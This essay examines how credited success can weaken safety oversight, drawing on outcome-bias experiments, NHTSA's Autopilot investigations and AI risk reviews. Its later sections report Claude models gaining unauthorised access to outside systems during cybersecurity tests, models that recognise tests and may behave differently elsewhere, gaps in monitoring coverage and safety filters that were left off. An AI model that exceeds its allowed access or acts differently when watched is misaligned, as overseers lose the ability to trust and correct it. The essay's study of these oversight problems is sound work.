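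In a random holdout, which lasts longer, the organisation withholds the system from a randomly chosen share of patients or places, as the American kidney trial did when it hid alerts for half of its patients. A smaller holdout deprives fewer people of a useful system but takes longer to measure the effect. If an alert really cuts the death rate from 7% to 5.6%, an even split needs about 9,400 patients, and the 4,700 without the alert would suffer about 66 avoidable deaths. By the formula above, a 10% holdout needs roughly 26,000 patients, of whom 2,600 go without the alert and suffer about 37 avoidable deaths. If the alert is harmful, however, the smaller holdout is worse, because many more patients get the alert before anyone finds out. Staff who learn from the alerts may also treat the holdout patients differently, which would hide part of the effect.

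The Massachusetts hospitals tested Epic's second sepsis model by running it silently, which means that the software made predictions but nobody saw them. Silent running protects patients from a bad model and gives a clean measure of accuracy, but it delays any benefit. It cannot measure the effect on patients, since no one acts on the predictions. The records can still be used later to identify which earlier patients would have triggered an alert.

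An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to continue a system, though it doesn't create a comparison group. New York City's speed cameras near schools operate under a state law that lapses unless legislators renew it. In July 2018 they missed the deadline, and the city had to switch off most of the cameras for about a month. A political dispute caused the lapse, not any finding about safety, so an expiry date can also remove a system that works. Linking renewal to a study agreed in advance would reduce that risk, though the study would have to be large enough to produce a result before the deadline.

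The same idea could apply to payment. In a 2022 article summarised by UCLA Health, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee recommend tying Medicare payment for AI to better outcomes for patients, not just better technical performance. Medicare continues to create separate payments for medical AI. *CMS Establishes New Billing Code for AI-Driven Calcium Analysis on CT Scans* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Medicare introduced a billing code in April 2026 for software that measures calcium on CT scans. Medicare could at first pay for such software only in randomly chosen regions, which would provide the comparison group that CAD never had. Access would then be unequal for a few years, which Congress was reluctant to accept for mammography.

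The British government, in its guidance on evaluating AI, asks for evidence that the system caused the result. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in 2024, and again in revised instructions in April 2025, to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it does not meet the requirements. But an agency can meet those requirements without a comparison group, and they don't apply to city police departments or private hospitals.

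## How credited success affects safety oversight

Misattributed success could mislead regulators and outside reviewers about how closely to watch a system. People who wrongly credit a system with good results may check it less, ask its maker for less data, or treat a period without accidents as proof of safety. Relaxing oversight is sensible if the system did cause its good record, because inspectors have limited time.

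Experiments show that good outcomes make people more trusting. It is much harder to show that a particular regulator did less because of a favorable statistic, or that more checking would have found a problem sooner.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each student rated this decision twice, far apart in a list of 15 cases. The man survived in one version and died in the other.

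The odds were the same in both versions of the case, and the researchers told the students to judge the quality of the doctor's thinking. The average rating was still 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. In the rest they gave equal ratings, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

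Baron and Hershey also found that people were more willing to let someone decide for them when that person's earlier decision had turned out well. This result is the closest to oversight, because a regulator also has to choose how much to leave to a company's judgement.

The original sample of twenty students was small, but a larger study found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered study by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Ratings of the decision were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success, a larger gap than in the original study. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating given after a success would be higher than a random rating given after a failure about 71% to 78% of the time. The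 gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should not count.

Judging a decision by its outcome is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can reveal what the decision-maker knew, which matters most when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. Manufacturers often have that motive with regulators, so a regulator would be foolish to ignore a manufacturer's crash record. The experiments gave people all the relevant odds, so they had no need to infer from the outcome what the decision-maker knew. The results therefore show that people overuse outcomes, but not how much weight a regulator should give them.

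### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event in which luck helped prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

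Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect what people do next. In one experiment, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People in that group were more likely to choose the riskier option. They seemed to feel safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

Some reassurance from a quiet period is justified, but less than people might expect. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident each month. It has a 67% chance of getting through 20 months without one:

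0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

An overseer would have to wait more than 12 years before the chance of a clean record fell below 5% for a system this dangerous. A near miss during that time should worry the overseer more, because it shows one way an accident could happen.

How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the summary of a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin. People underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. An article from AIHA, a professional association for workplace health, calls the research on this "unequivocal", but the leading researchers it names are the same three.

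These experiments make the claim about oversight plausible, but they mostly tested individuals reading short scenarios, and none of the participants had to decide how often to inspect something. A safety agency has specialists, legal duties and its own data, and its staff can challenge one another.

### Two investigations of Autopilot

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. It closed the case on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect. In its closing report, NHTSA also claimed that crash rates had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, but that figure depended on records with missing mileage.

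On the day NHTSA released its report, Bloomberg ran the headline "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes", according to Quality Control Systems Corp. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted the sentence from the report that gave the figure. The crash rates covered all driving after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, according to a footnote in the report.

Outsiders could not check the calculation for almost two years. Quality Control Systems Corp. requested the data on 24 February 2017, and NHTSA said it expected to respond by 14 April. The company heard nothing more and sued on 28 June. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government handed over the data only after a court ruled against NHTSA's position.

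NHTSA opened a new Autopilot investigation in 2021 and expanded it in June 2022. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) describes what it found in 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little information, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something, although an attentive driver would have had time to respond | 211 |
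| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer | 111 |

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve driver warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another to check whether the recall had worked.

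NHTSA published a badly flawed figure in the report that closed its first investigation, withheld the data behind the figure, and later found a serious problem with the same system. Almost seven years passed between the closing report and the recall. These facts don't show that the figure caused the delay, and the passage containing the figure doesn't give it as a reason for closing the case.

The problem was also harder to see in 2016. NHTSA's data then covered 43,781 cars, compared with about two million in the second investigation. At the same number of crashes per car, the smaller fleet would have produced only about 10 crashes of the kinds in the table:

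467 × (43,781 ÷ 2,031,220) ≈ 10

This comparison is rough because the cars had been on the road for different lengths of time, but investigators would have struggled to see a pattern in 10 crashes.

Later events also cast some doubt on whether the figure was the main reason NHTSA held back. The agency called its own calculation "cursory" in May 2018 but did not open the next investigation until 2021. If confidence in the figure had been holding it back, it might have acted sooner after losing that confidence. Still, the figure could have mattered in 2017, when NHTSA was deciding whether to keep the case open. Internal emails from that time could show whether it did.

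Even a correct figure for Autosteer's effect on crashes would have been a poor reason for NHTSA to stop investigating. Autosteer could have reduced crashes overall while also letting some drivers stop watching the road, and NHTSA could have investigated that problem without disputing the benefit. The 467 crashes in the agency's second investigation are good evidence of weak driver supervision, but without mileage data they can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous on average.

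### Crash reports without mileage

A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. It does not require them to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive.

If a company's crash reports double from one year to the next, NHTSA can't tell from the reports whether the cars have become more dangerous or have driven more miles.

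In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to close this gap. They want companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also want reports of incidents without a crash, such as cars blocking emergency vehicles or passing a stopped school bus. Their main example was Tesla's advertising for Full Self-Driving, which compared unlike kinds of crashes.

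According to the letter, NHTSA says the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects and was not designed to compare companies' crash rates. The senators reply that this confirms the problem, because companies promote their cars with safety statistics that the regulator lacks the data to check.

NHTSA is right that an investigator can find a defect without a crash rate, as the second Autopilot investigation showed. But mileage data would still improve an early-warning system, because a simple count of crashes can hide a sudden rise in the crash rate. Collecting mileage should be fairly easy, since cars already record how far they travel. Detailed figures on road types and weather would take more work.

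The senators also worry that misleading statistics could make drivers rely too heavily on Full Self-Driving and make it harder for NHTSA to judge the risks. Both effects are plausible, but the letter does not show that either has happened. It also refers to NHTSA's continuing investigations of Tesla, so the company's favourable statistics have not ended official scrutiny.

### When nothing has gone badly wrong

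For the most capable general-purpose AI models, the good outcome is often that no catastrophe has happened. Developers could credit this to alignment training, which is meant to give models acceptable aims, or to safeguards such as monitoring. But the models may not yet be able to do that much damage.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's Claude models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that their known misalignment would probably cause little harm. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the possible harm.

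METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

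The cause matters because limited capability stops protecting people as models improve. In this invented example, two developers start with the same overall risk of a catastrophe:

| Developer and model | Model could cause a catastrophe | Model would try | Safeguards would fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, current model | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| A, more capable model | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
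| B, current model | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.05% |
| B, more capable model | 100% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% |

The overall risk is the product of the other three numbers, assuming each already accounts for the ones before it. Developer A is safe for now because its model is weak, while developer B is safe because its model is very unlikely to attempt harm. Neither has had a catastrophe, so their records look identical. But a more capable model multiplies A's risk by 50 and only doubles B's. If A credits its record to good alignment, it may release the stronger model without better safeguards.

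AI capabilities are rising quickly enough to make this a practical concern. In November 2026, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that automates AI research, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

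Good behaviour in tests is also harder to credit to alignment when a model identifies the situation as a likely test, because it might behave differently elsewhere. METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report was about this problem, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of the August report.

Anthropic acknowledges other weaknesses in its argument, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that capabilities or behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. It commented on METR's October review before publication and had the right to veto it. METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions, and Anthropic redacted nothing. METR calls the review "relatively lightweight" because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

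### How much a clean record proves

Outside reviewers also use the absence of incidents as evidence. In a March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. That reasoning is fair, because millions of users give problems many chances to appear. But public use is weaker evidence about behaviour that a model shows only rarely, or only when it has access to something important.

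A clean record also depends on how well people have searched for problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were in cybersecurity tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident from January.

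Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious as the first four. The wider search provides much better evidence than the July search, but it still depends on the software and Claude detecting the signs.

Safeguards can also get credit for preventing harm while they are switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, and nobody noticed. The filters therefore can't be credited if those conversations led to no harm.

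None of this shows that a good record has made Anthropic or its reviewers complacent. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk in high-stakes settings to "low", even though no catastrophe had occurred. METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the reasoning behind that conclusion. These cases show how misattributed success could weaken oversight of AI, but they also show people trying to avoid it.

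### The cost of waiting for proof

If a system works, requiring proof before anyone can use it may lead to avoidable deaths. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, appear to cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, but they have not driven far enough to show a difference in fatal crashes. A regulator that required proof that the cars reduce deaths before allowing them on the road would have blocked the driving that could provide that proof.

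The best policy depends on how likely the system is to help and how long the study takes. Suppose a new hospital alert has a 50% chance of preventing 100 deaths a year across a region, a 10% chance of causing 50 deaths a year, and a 40% chance of having no effect. Without a study, the region would keep the alert for ten years whatever its effect. If the region ran a study, it would learn the effect and keep the alert only if it helped.

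| Policy | Expected deaths prevented over ten years |
|---|---|
| Every hospital gets the alert now, with no study | 450 |
| No hospital gets it until a one-year study elsewhere is finished | 450 |
| No hospital gets it until a three-year study elsewhere is finished | 350 |
| A random half of hospitals get it during a one-year study | About 473 |

Waiting three years would be a serious mistake in this example, and waiting one year would be no better than adopting the alert untested. Giving the alert to half the hospitals works best because some patients benefit immediately and overseers still learn whether to keep it. The numbers are invented, and real studies can give wrong answers, but the example shows why overseers don't have to choose between immediate use everywhere and a long ban.

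Releasing a powerful AI model warrants more caution than introducing a hospital alert, because a hospital can switch off a harmful alert but nobody can undo a catastrophe caused by the model. However, delaying a useful model also has drawbacks.

### What overseers could require

The objection about delay hardly applies to data that companies already have. A regulator could require monthly reports of mileage, fleet size and crash counts while the cars stay on the road. AI developers could likewise report how many conversations they monitored, what share of all use those conversations made up, and how well the monitoring caught problems planted as a test. If a company then reported no incidents, the regulator would have some idea of how thoroughly it had looked.

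A regulator that publishes a safety claim should also publish its rules for missing data and let independent analysts repeat the calculation from the original records. Outsiders found the error in NHTSA's Autosteer calculation only when they could see how the agency had treated each car with missing mileage. Crash counts and total mileage alone might not have revealed the error, because NHTSA had done the division correctly.

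Some of those records are sensitive. NHTSA cited competitive harm to Tesla, and Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is partly a safety concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. This confidential access is much better than no outside review, but readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement.

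Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is not enough for developing safety standards. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only better at alignment tests. More open evidence would let researchers debate the methods as well as the conclusions. Sharing data can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic discovered the fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts to give to METR.

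Overseers could also require developers to state, for every safety claim, what makes the system safe and under what conditions the claim would stop being true. If a developer says its model is safe because it cannot carry out a serious attack, the claim should expire when a more capable model arrives. If the claim relies on monitoring, the developer should have to show that the monitoring is switched on.
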